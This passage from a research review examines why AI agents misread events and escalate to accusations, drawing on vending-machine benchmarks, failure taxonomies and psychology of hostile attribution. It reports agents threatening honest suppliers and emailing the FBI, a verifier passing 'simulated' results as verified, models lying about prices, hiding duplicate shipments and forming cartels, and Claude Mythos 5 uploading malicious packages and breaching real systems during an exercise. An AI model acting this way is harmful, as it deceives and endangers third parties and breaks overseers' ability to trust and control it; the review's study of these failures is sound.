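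The agents acted on the contradicting evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. Together these 60 runs are 88% of those that contained such evidence. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated", then reported those gyms as verified anyway.

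The typical mistake occurred 18% of the way through a run and did not show in the result until another 67% of the run had passed.

These figures depend on labels that no human has checked. Claude labelled every run, with a separate copy of the model reading each trace. In 88 runs, the researchers could compare Claude's choice of starting point with an earlier human judgement of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 52. A labeller who knows that a run failed may also find a contradiction more obvious than it was at the time.

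The choice of runs matters even more, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself will often succeed, so its run will not be in the sample. The 88% therefore means that these runs seldom failed for lack of evidence. It does not measure how often agents in general ignore contrary evidence.

Rahman and colleagues also included successful runs. Their 2,518 traces come from Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models working on software, computer-use and science tasks. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement on where the mistake was, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Two Gemini models then sorted the mistakes into types and judged whether the agent had noticed them.

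In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never noticed it. When an agent did notice, the environment had usually shown it an error message. When nothing had visibly gone wrong, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The Gemini models judged whether agents noticed from their written reasoning, so they would have missed an agent that noticed its mistake but did not write that down.

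The same study helps to explain why the visible error is often the wrong place to look. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but only 35% of them were new errors. The rest followed from something earlier. Among mistakes of reasoning, 69% were new, and among mistakes of memory, 74%. An agent that sees a rejected command may correct the command, while the false belief that led to it stays where it was. (Not every failure has a single origin. In about 43% of failed runs the annotators found no turning point, and the trouble built up gradually.)

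The two taxonomies give a more mixed picture of how much lost memory contributes. Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,100 traces from GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents into seven kinds of failure. On a set of 40 traces, the model's agreement with a human expert was 0.84, higher than the 0.61 between two experts. Lost text, overlooked instructions and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures. Most of the rest were errors in planning, following instructions or reading the environment, or earlier mistakes carried forward. Song and colleagues have no category for lost text, which makes sense because their tasks were short. A failure can also fit several categories. For example, if an agent loses a message about a delivery, assumes the goods have come and plans its day around them, the failure could be classed as lost text, a false assumption or a planning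 error.

Agents rarely check what has happened partly because they usually have to decide to, and nothing in an ordinary-looking history prompts that decision. Backlund and Petersson noticed that after giving its helper a job, Sonnet often asked what had happened, while most other models moved on without asking. Sonnet was also the most successful model on average, though with so few models this may be a coincidence.

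Agents may also stop looking too soon. Luo and colleagues ran their experiments once with a fixed number of steps and once with agents free to stop early. On a puzzle about sequences of letters, Qwen3-235b averaged 99 tool calls in the fixed runs and 25 when it could stop early, and its score fell by more than six points. Stopping early did not always hurt, as DeepSeek-V3 cut its calls from 71 to 12 in a simulated genetics laboratory and did slightly better. Making an agent continue did not reliably help either. GLM-4.5's scores on the grid puzzle peaked at 125 steps and were lower at 150.

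Even when an agent detects a problem, it may not correct the belief that caused it. In 34 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the agent responded in some way, usually with a new attempt or a new plan. None of these responses removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same loop returned in another form. The agent that ended up writing to the FBI had also tried one approach after another, but the published messages show no sign that it went back to check whether its delivery had arrived.

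## Why does a wrong belief lead to blame instead of a second look?

An agent that accuses an honest supplier may be reasoning correctly from a false premise rather than being especially suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference one wrong premise can make.

### A sound inference from a false premise

Suppose that 1% of suppliers are fraudulent and never deliver, while the other 99% are honest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On the morning of the due date, an agent checks its storage and finds an empty shelf. The probability that its supplier is a fraud is now

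P(fraud | empty) = P(fraud) × P(empty | fraud) ÷ [P(fraud) × P(empty | fraud) + P(honest) × P(empty | honest)],

where the upright bar means "given". The formula takes the chance of a fraudulent supplier and an empty shelf together, and divides it by the chance of an empty shelf for any reason. A fraud never delivers, so P(empty | fraud) is 1. The answer then depends on how often the shelf would be empty at that hour with an honest supplier.

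If an honest delivery has an even chance of coming after the morning check, the probability of fraud is

(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

The empty shelf has doubled the suspicion, but fraud is still very unlikely. Now suppose the agent thinks that goods are almost always in storage by the morning of the due date, so that an honest supplier would leave the shelf empty only 0.1% of the time. The same formula gives

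(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

The second agent has the same evidence and general opinion of suppliers as the first, and is wrong only about the delivery time.

If the agents check again that evening and the goods are on the shelf, the probability of fraud falls to zero for both, because a fraudulent supplier never delivers. If the shelf is still empty, even the first agent has reason to worry. If 99% of honest deliveries that miss the morning arrive by evening, the first agent should now put the probability of fraud at about 67%, and could reasonably write to the supplier.

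The false premise also makes the check look less useful. The first agent expects to find the goods that evening about 97 times in 100. The second expects to find them only about 9 times in 100, so another look can seem unnecessary. It should still look, because checking takes almost no effort and, by its own estimate, accusing the supplier without checking carries about a 9% chance of blaming an honest one.

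This account fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, which checked its storage only once, and too early. It also fits Gemini 3, which was sure the year was 2024. If it had been, news articles from 2025 would almost have to be forgeries.

However, the 91% also depends on assuming that parcels don't go missing for innocent reasons and that the agent is right about the delivery hour. The table shows what happens when the agent relaxes either assumption.

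| What the agent assumes | Chance of an empty shelf if the supplier is honest | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The goods may well come later in the day | 50% | 2% |
| The goods are almost surely there by morning | 0.1% | 91% |
| As above, but 2% of honest parcels get lost | 2.1% | 32% |
| Almost surely there, but with a 10% chance that the agent has the hour wrong | 5.1% | 17% |

A mistaken agent blames someone only if it is also overconfident. If the agent had thought there was a one-in-ten chance it was wrong about the time, it would have had little reason to accuse anyone.

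Models can be overconfident when sources conflict. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave models a search tool and a simulated internet, and in one condition added misleading material. The models' accuracy fell sharply, but they remained confident in their wrong answers. They also hardly searched more, with GPT-5 averaging 6.61 tool calls per question with the misleading material and 6.45 without it. The models were only answering questions, so the result shows that a model can fail to look further when evidence conflicts, but not that it will then blame someone.

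The email to the FBI is harder to explain as sound inference. Even if the closure had been real, a later charge would most likely mean that nobody had cancelled the billing, which must happen far more often than a criminal breaking into a vending machine system to take $2 a day. The false belief about the closure explains why the agent objected to the charge, but not why it saw a crime. A false belief explains even less about MJ Rathbun's reaction, because that agent had understood the refusal correctly.

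### Complaints the model has read

Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next piece of text in documents people have written. People who write to a supplier threatening legal action, or to the police about missing money, usually believe that someone has wronged them. An agent's note that it was "charged, but nothing delivered" could be the opening of such a letter, so the model may continue it with an accusation.

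The messages Backlund and Petersson published contain details that seem to come from such documents. Claude 3.5 Haiku told its helper to prepare an SC-100, a real California small claims form, and to arrange "service of process", the formal delivery of court papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cited the federal computer fraud law, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The simulation had no courts or police, so the models must have learned these details elsewhere.

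This shows where the agents got their wording, but it is weaker evidence about why they made accusations. Models have presumably also read many polite questions about late parcels, and in its best run Sonnet wrote ordinary business emails to its suppliers. The explanation still needs a reason why an agent would imitate accusing letters rather than polite ones. It also fits the later messages less well, since real lawyers do not give one second's notice or promise a "thermonuclear" court filing.

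Some models may also have a more specific tendency to report crimes. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* staged realistic misconduct in front of agents and recorded whether they told outsiders, such as a regulator, without being asked. How often they did varied widely between model families. If Sonnet has this tendency, it would help explain why the agent wrote to the FBI once it believed a crime was under way, but not why it believed that.

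### Instructions that favour conflict

An agent's instructions can also make it more combative. MJ Rathbun's personality file, for example, included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. But nothing in Backlund and Petersson's description of their test encourages an agent to quarrel, so such instructions cannot explain every case.

It is also unclear how deeply a prompt changes the way a model interprets events. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, told Qwen-2.5 to "act paranoid" and got a superficial imitation, interrupted by reminders that the model was an AI and by advice to seek professional help. A personality file might work better because it does not name a disorder and so is less likely to trigger such disclaimers, and Rathbun's post had none.

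### Suspecting everything except itself

Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to blame its tools before considering that it might have misclicked. People similarly often blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character or ability, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in six models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They used 200 records of failed work, which GPT-5.1 wrote so that the fault could lie either with the agent or with something outside it, such as vague instructions. In half the records the agent worked for a person, and in the other half it carried out another agent's plan. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent and once as an outside reviewer. The table shows how often each model blamed an outside cause when judging as the agent.

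| Model | Working for a person | Working with another agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 65% |

When the models reviewed the records about two agents as observers, they blamed an outside cause only 35% to 47% of the time, so being cast as the agent made them readier to blame something else. But when the agent was working for a person, every model blamed the agent more often than not, even when cast as that agent. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94% of these records.

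The records had no correct answers, so these figures do not show that any model was wrong. Li and colleagues also tested three models on finance and database questions where they could verify the cause of a failure. The models had to decide whether they had lacked evidence, reasoned badly or answered correctly. They chose the right label between 34% and 56% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. An agent this bad at recognizing its own mistakes will sometimes blame a tool or a colleague that did nothing wrong. Still, the outside causes in these tests were things like a vague request or missing evidence, and a model could choose one without believing that anyone meant harm.

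### No way to stop, and a growing file of complaints

Another possible cause is the vending machine test's automatic reminder to continue the mission. An agent that believes its business is dead might have no reply to this order that would end the exchange.

The order of the messages does not support this explanation of the FBI email, though the reminder may have played a part afterwards. The first reminder that Backlund and Petersson print from that run, at message 390, came after the email. They may have left out earlier ones, but the agent could also have paused at any time with its wait_for_next_day tool, without arguing with the program. Other agents did wait. For example, when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini seemed to get stuck waiting from one day to the next instead of trying to sell anything.

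An agent's earlier accusations may also encourage later ones, much as arithmetic errors led to more errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover. Haiku's letters look like an example, since their deadlines kept getting shorter although nothing about the order had changed.

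This could explain how a quarrel grows, but it cannot explain the first accusation, because the history has none to copy. The experiments also measured arithmetic errors, not accusations, and models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it acts, yet it kept recording attacks by an adversary it had imagined.

### Noticing and interpreting

None of these explanations requires hostile attribution bias, a general habit of seeing ill will. Psychologists have long studied this bias in people. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of being cut off in traffic. One driver takes this for carelessness, while another takes it for aggression and starts tailgating.

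Crick and Dodge made this kind of interpretation one step in a model of how children respond to each other, which they revised in *A review and reformulation of social information-processing mechanisms in children's social adjustment* (1994). In *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias in women?*, a study of twins and siblings, the model has six steps:

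1. The child notices cues in the situation.
2. The child interprets them.
3. The child forms a goal.
4. The child recalls one or more possible responses.
5. The child evaluates the responses and chooses one.
6. The child acts.

A bias at any step makes aggression more likely. Separating the first two steps is especially useful for understanding agents. A boy who is hit in the back by a ball may not notice that the girl who threw it was looking the other way, or he may notice and still think she aimed at him. He accuses her in both cases, but a better look at what happened would help only in the first.

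Agents can go wrong at either step. Haiku missed a cue when it failed to notice that its goods had arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that its web search had worked but fitted this into its theory of an adversary, so more evidence might not have helped.

Psychologists usually test the interpretation step with short stories. In the typical study, as described in *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, children read about someone who provokes them or causes them a problem, often without a clear motive, and then say what that person intended. Aggressive children are more likely than others to see hostility in the unclear cases. According to *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, this tendency is linked more consistently to reactive aggression, which is a response to a perceived provocation, than to proactive aggression,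 which is a way to get something. The agents' threats are closer to reactive aggression.

*Accidental and Ambiguous Situations Reveal Specific Social Information Processing Biases and Deficits* measured the two steps separately in the same adolescents, who watched videos of accidental, ambiguous and clearly hostile acts. Those in the lowest of three groups by cognitive level noticed fewer cues and saw more hostile intent, whichever kind of act they were watching. Because the two problems can occur together, it is risky to infer either one from an angry response alone.

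Hostile attribution does not explain all aggression in people. *Intergenerational Transmission of Family Violence*, a review, describes a study of why children who see violence at home are more likely to be violent towards a partner later. The responses the children could think of, and how acceptable they found them, accounted for the link, while noticing cues and hostile attribution did not. An agent might likewise threaten a supplier mainly because it did not consider a milder response.

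The comparison with people has limits too. In *Children's Defensive Mindset*, Dodge (2024) describes hostile attribution as part of a pattern that also includes constant alertness to threat, rage and, in males, testosterone release. A language model has no hormones, so an agent's accusation can resemble a person's without having the same causes.

### What tests of language models have found

Nobody appears to have published a test of hostile attribution in agents. Such a test would give an agent correct information about an ambiguous setback, like a late parcel, and count how often the agent blamed somebody's bad intentions. In most of the related studies, models answered questions about other people's behavior.

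Lyu and colleagues used a questionnaire with 15 short stories. In one, the reader walks past some teenagers and hears them laugh. People wrote down why the characters had acted as they did and how they themselves would respond. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large to score these answers for hostility as trained human raters would. The models learned to recognize hostile attributions in people's answers, but this is not evidence that the models make such attributions themselves.

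Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested how three models explain success and failure, using 140,000 prompts about people of different genders, nationalities, races and religions. In a typical prompt, Amina fails her programming class and the model chooses between low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. The researchers calculated

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck),

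where each p is the probability that the model gives to that explanation. A positive d means that the model mainly credits or blames the person, and a negative d that it mainly points to circumstances. The answers varied with the person's identity. When two people failed together, all three models put more of the failure down to the people themselves than when one person failed alone. This is a bias in attribution, but it is not hostile attribution, because no option said that somebody else had caused the failure on purpose.

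*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies blame directly. In one of its stories, a general orders a strike on either of two buildings without knowing that one has workers inside. A platoon leader who does know picks that building. The models rated how responsible and how blameworthy each person was on a four-level scale. On questions where two human experts agreed with each other, the best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, gave exactly the same rating as the experts 58% of the time.

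Yu and colleagues also found that they could tell from the internal activity of five smaller models whether a character in a story had acted deliberately. When they strengthened or weakened that signal, the models' ratings of responsibility and blame rose or fell as theories of human judgement predict. So an agent that wrongly decides a supplier is ignoring it on purpose will probably blame the supplier more, much as a person would. But the stories stated the facts, so the study does not show how readily a model reaches such a conclusion when the facts are unclear.

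In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the models judged events they had taken part in, which is closer to an agent's situation. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B played a game of risk in pairs and rated how much of the credit or blame for each outcome was their own. People claimed more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, and the agents did so less. This may be partly because the agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials. The study measured how partners shared blame for a bad outcome, but not whether they thought either of them had meant to cause it.

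Milano and Marocco showed that training can produce hostile attribution. They gave Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 about 1,000 everyday situations, such as a neighbor looking at one's house, and trained them to choose a suspicious response every time. The models output only the number of their choice. Afterwards, Llama-3 gave an average probability of 89% to persecutory readings of ambiguous events, compared with 18% for a version trained to choose healthy responses. Because these models were deliberately trained to be suspicious, the result doesn't show how suspicious ordinary models are.

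In the closest test of how readily ordinary models attribute malice, they attributed less of it than people did. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for services he never provided. Depending on the version, the doctor keeps quiet or reports him. Gemma 4, four recent Claude models and five models from the researchers' earlier work all gave lower ratings than people did for how much the doctor who reported the fraud wanted to harm the colleague. One of the five earlier models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the manifesto in the AI Village.

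To check whether the models had suspected malice but not reported it, Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity. The two matched for harmful motives, so Gemma did not seem to have an unreported suspicion.

In a similar story, an employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers. When people explained his behavior in their own words, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on the version of the story, said he wanted to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. The figure rose to between 55% and 93% when the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, but was 7% or less when they added a sentence about him moving an armchair.

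These results count against the idea that models generally assume people have bad motives, although they come from stories about whistleblowers who had done nothing to the model. They also show how much one sentence of context can change a model's view of someone's motives. An agent's own notes might have a similar effect. Once the agent has written that a supplier took the money and sent nothing, it has a reason to see the supplier's next vague email as part of a fraud, even if the note is false.

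## Do more capable models misread events less often?

In 2025, every model that Backlund and Petersson tested failed badly in some runs. By late 2026, the best models could run a simulated vending machine for a year and make thousands of dollars. It is unclear whether they also misread events less often, because nobody appears to have counted how often newer models mistake a fee, a delay or a refund for a crime.

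### Higher profits on a new test

Andon Labs has retired the original test. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes the new version, in which the agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The table shows some of the average balances from Andon Labs' September 2026 post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, with all but the smallest rounded to the nearest $100.

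| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Profits have not risen with every release. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, for example, while the Grok models improved steadily.

The best models have also become more consistent. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists a margin of $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5, over five runs each. The lowest of five results can be at most four standard errors below the average. If the margins are standard errors, the reading that allows the widest spread between runs, Astra's worst run ended above $11,000 and Opus 5's at about $2,800 or more. Neither model had a run like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst, in which it sold nothing.

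The report to the FBI came from a business that had stopped trading, so this is some evidence that the conditions for such a report have become less common. But an agent could accuse an honest supplier and still finish the year with a good profit.

The test has changed along with the models. The agent now has better tools for notes and reminders, and its instructions mention the daily fee and explain that goods will appear in its storage inventory when they arrive. Sonnet made mistakes about both the fee and the arrival of goods, so the older models might also have done better with these instructions. To separate the effect of the newer models from that of the changed test, someone would have to run old and new models on the same version and count their accusations.

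Ranking agents by profit can also favor one that does very little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales, and an agent without customers has few events to misread.

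### When some suppliers really are dishonest

In Vending-Bench 2, some suppliers try to exploit the agent, for instance by offering one thing and delivering another. Deliveries can also be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. An agent may therefore be right to complain of fraud, and may be losing money to a dishonest supplier if it never does.

Claude Opus 4.8 was too trusting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as the older Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also left its vending machine mostly empty and kept a dozen overlapping notes on its business.

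Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window sooner, so it had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects the agent forgot more as a result. If so, longer reasoning can leave an agent with a poorer record of its business, even if each step is better thought out.

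A letter quoted on Hacker News, apparently from a run with Claude Fable 5, resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's campaign against its supplier. The agent announces a payment dispute over $451.15, a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general, and a small claims case. It asks only for the amount it paid plus costs, whereas Haiku demanded far more than the price of its order. The agent could still be mistaken, because the supplier may have kept the money or the goods may have been late, and both can happen in the test. Only the simulation's record of the order could show which happened.

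Andon Labs could measure misreading directly, because it decides which suppliers are dishonest. For each model, it would need the share of honest suppliers that the agent accused and the share of dishonest ones that it trusted. The second figure is necessary because an agent that trusts every supplier never makes a false accusation.

### Claude Opus 5's record

Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the result partly to misconduct by the model, which invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

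This account treats two tests as one. The record comes from runs in which Opus 5 had no rivals, as TechFeed explains. The broken agreements come from the Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. In the July game, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

Opus 5 had a real reason to complain in one Arena quarrel. Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch article, describes how Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

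Opus wrote Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but added that it would not report Sol to the management because undercutting a rival was competition, not fraud. Opus had lost more in a day than the $2 loss that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to contact the FBI, and Sol had in fact broken a promise. Even so, Opus did not mistake its loss for fraud, as Sonnet had.

When Opus then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Opus had gone below the agreed minimum, but Sol had done so first. Sol may have believed Opus had wronged it, or it may have been using the complaint as another way to hurt a competitor. Grievances are harder to count when agents deceive each other, because an agent may make an accusation as a tactic without believing it.

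The quarrel suggests that Opus 5's misconduct on that occasion rested on an accurate view of its business. Andon Labs also reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, which would be hard to do without tracking its rivals' prices. Andon Labs' method of counting lies gives further support, but only for the facts the model lied about. It excludes honest mistakes by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

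Opus 5.5 provides the clearest example. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged roughly the resulting amounts. It also claimed that its three weeks of business with that distributor had lasted months. Unlike Haiku, which had failed to notice that its goods had arrived, Grok 4.7 noticed that the same goods had arrived twice. It then wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

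Still, Andon Labs says it needed its strict rule because models "misremember prices all the time", so even models that earn thousands of dollars make state-tracking errors. Misremembering a price usually gives an agent no reason to feel cheated, but it could if the price is one a supplier had agreed to charge.

### Twenty machines and nobody to accuse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a larger business to run, with 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse. The agent started with 40,000 yuan and managed the business for 180 simulated days. It could choose from 1,372 products, and it paid 35 yuan for each day that staff visited a machine. The researchers based customer demand on sales records from a real vending company.

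The comparison covers five models and a simple program that followed fixed rules. The program estimated demand from the last 30 days, counted stock and outstanding orders, and restocked each site weekly. The table shows final cash plus unexpired stock at cost, in thousands of yuan. Each model had three runs, and the program's figure comes from one.

| Agent | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
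| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | n/a |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so all three times. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although changes in demand could explain some of the slowdown.

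Shi and colleagues describe four kinds of failure from the traces but don't estimate how common they are. In one, Kimi K3 sent staff 49 restocking instructions on day 170, and the system rejected all of them because the warehouse did not have enough of those products. The agent had seen that it held 4,701 items in total, and another order was still on its way. A similar mistake began Sonnet's decline in 2025, but Kimi K3 ended the day and waited for the delivery.

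In another run, Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, although it already had 2,158 unsold units of one of them. DeepSeek paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four units of a product for each of several sites when only three units were left. It corrected the request that day but not the plan that produced it, and made the same impossible request five days later.

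None of these failures involved a grievance, but AutoVend gives agents little opportunity for one. None of their 18 tools sends a message, so they have nobody to threaten. Their instructions list the fees and warn that deliveries may be late, each day's report lists delayed orders, and an agent whose instruction is rejected is told why. Kimi K3's calm response may be due as much to this information as to the model.

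### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In the vending tests, a model can be correct in believing that nothing is real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 deciding that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", and the customers were in fact simulated. Other Claude models wrongly held the same belief and broke into real companies' computers.

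Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, breaking into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text. The model's instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its target through PyPI, a public library that programmers install Python software from. It registered an account and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

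The model noticed signs that this was not a simulation. It wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it recognized that uploading to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

To test whether the model could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model described the results as simulated after 72% of its actions, clearly judged them real after 1%, and did not address the question after the rest. This gap is partly expected because the copies were asked directly and had not seen the instruction saying that there was no internet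 access. But the model should have given that instruction, which was written before the exercise, less weight as hundreds of contrary results arrived, and it did not do so in this run.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero. It rose again to about 40% after the program replaced the history with a summary a second time, which suggests that the old text had helped sustain the model's belief that it wasn't affecting real systems.

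After its target machine shut down, a second model, which Anthropic has not released, investigated at length whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it had reached a sealed copy of the entire internet. In the original run, the model took 31% of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, while fresh copies of the model took 66% of it that way. The model attacked neighboring machines on the network until it recognized a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

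These cases resemble the grievances in that the agent kept a premise despite evidence against it and interpreted new events to fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a successful web search as a clue to how its adversary's filter worked, much as Mythos 5 explained real security scanners as part of the game. But Gemini mistook harmless events for an attack, while Mythos 5 believed that the attacks it was carrying out were a harmless exercise, and it blamed nobody. Mythos 5's premise also allowed it to continue the task, whereas the vending machine agent stopped work because it believed its business had closed.

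It is less certain that Mythos 5 fully believed its premise. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' belief that their targets were simulated, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described them as private notes, compared with 13% otherwise. In another test, Anthropic edited the record to include stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside the exercise about as often as before. In the third incident that Anthropic studied in depth, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

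 (Anthropic has so far studied the remaining incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.)

When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the test cannot show how they would act on the real internet. On a separate test, the same two models had the lowest rates of biased reasoning of any model Anthropic had released. Greater capability may not be the reason, because Anthropic found that more alignment training lowered the rate on that test, and Mythos 5 did worse than other models on tests of this kind.

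## Is the misreading the cause of the escalation?

In most of the known cases, a false belief came before the accusation, but other problems could also have led to it. For example, an agent that cannot fill its vending machine because it is wrong about the delivery time is also losing money, has failed at the same task many times, and keeps rereading its own alarmed messages.

The claim that errors start the escalation, and not motives, can be set out as an argument with three premises:

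1. The episode begins with a false belief about the facts.
2. Given that belief, the drastic act is a reasonable response.
3. If the agent gives up the belief, the escalation stops.

Premises 1 and 2 would make sense of the agent's behavior without assuming a hostile motive. The argument also needs premise 3, because a belief can come before an act, and even seem to justify it, without causing it.

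| Agent | False belief about the facts | What the belief would have justified | Did a correction end the quarrel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Its business had closed | Asking why the fee continued | Nobody corrected it |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Its order had never come | Asking for a refund | It kept the belief |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its clicks had landed where it aimed | Reporting a bug | Yes, for a time |
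| Claudius | It had spoken to "Sarah" | Asking why Andon Labs did not know her | No, a second false belief did |
| Gemini 3 | The year was 2024 | Doubting articles dated 2025 | Yes, after its own search |
| MJ Rathbun | None about the refusal | Objecting to the rule | Does not apply |

### Where the episodes begin

Premise 1 holds for every agent in the table except MJ Rathbun. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to publish cases in which an agent made an absurd mistake. A fair test would start with a sample of unfounded accusations, however they arose, and trace each one back to its cause.

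The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run offers better evidence. The agent paid the same $2 fee for days before it announced the closure, and none of the messages Backlund and Petersson print from that time objects to it. The agent's belief about its business changed while the fee stayed the same. The comparison isn't perfect, since by then the agent also thought it was running out of time.

Premise 1 is only interesting if it is about facts that the agent could have checked without guessing at anyone's motives. Every unfounded accusation includes a false belief that somebody did wrong, so counting those beliefs would make the premise true by definition. This rules out defending the premise by saying that MJ Rathbun falsely believed Shambaugh had rejected its code out of insecurity.

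A better defence is that the agent wrongly thought its code was worth merging. If it had known that the speedup was fragile, it might have had no complaint. But its complaint was that Shambaugh closed the request because of who had submitted it, and it was right about that, so the case is probably an exception to premise 1. The main doubt is whether the agent acted alone, because an attack ordered by its operator would be little evidence of how agents come to feel wronged.

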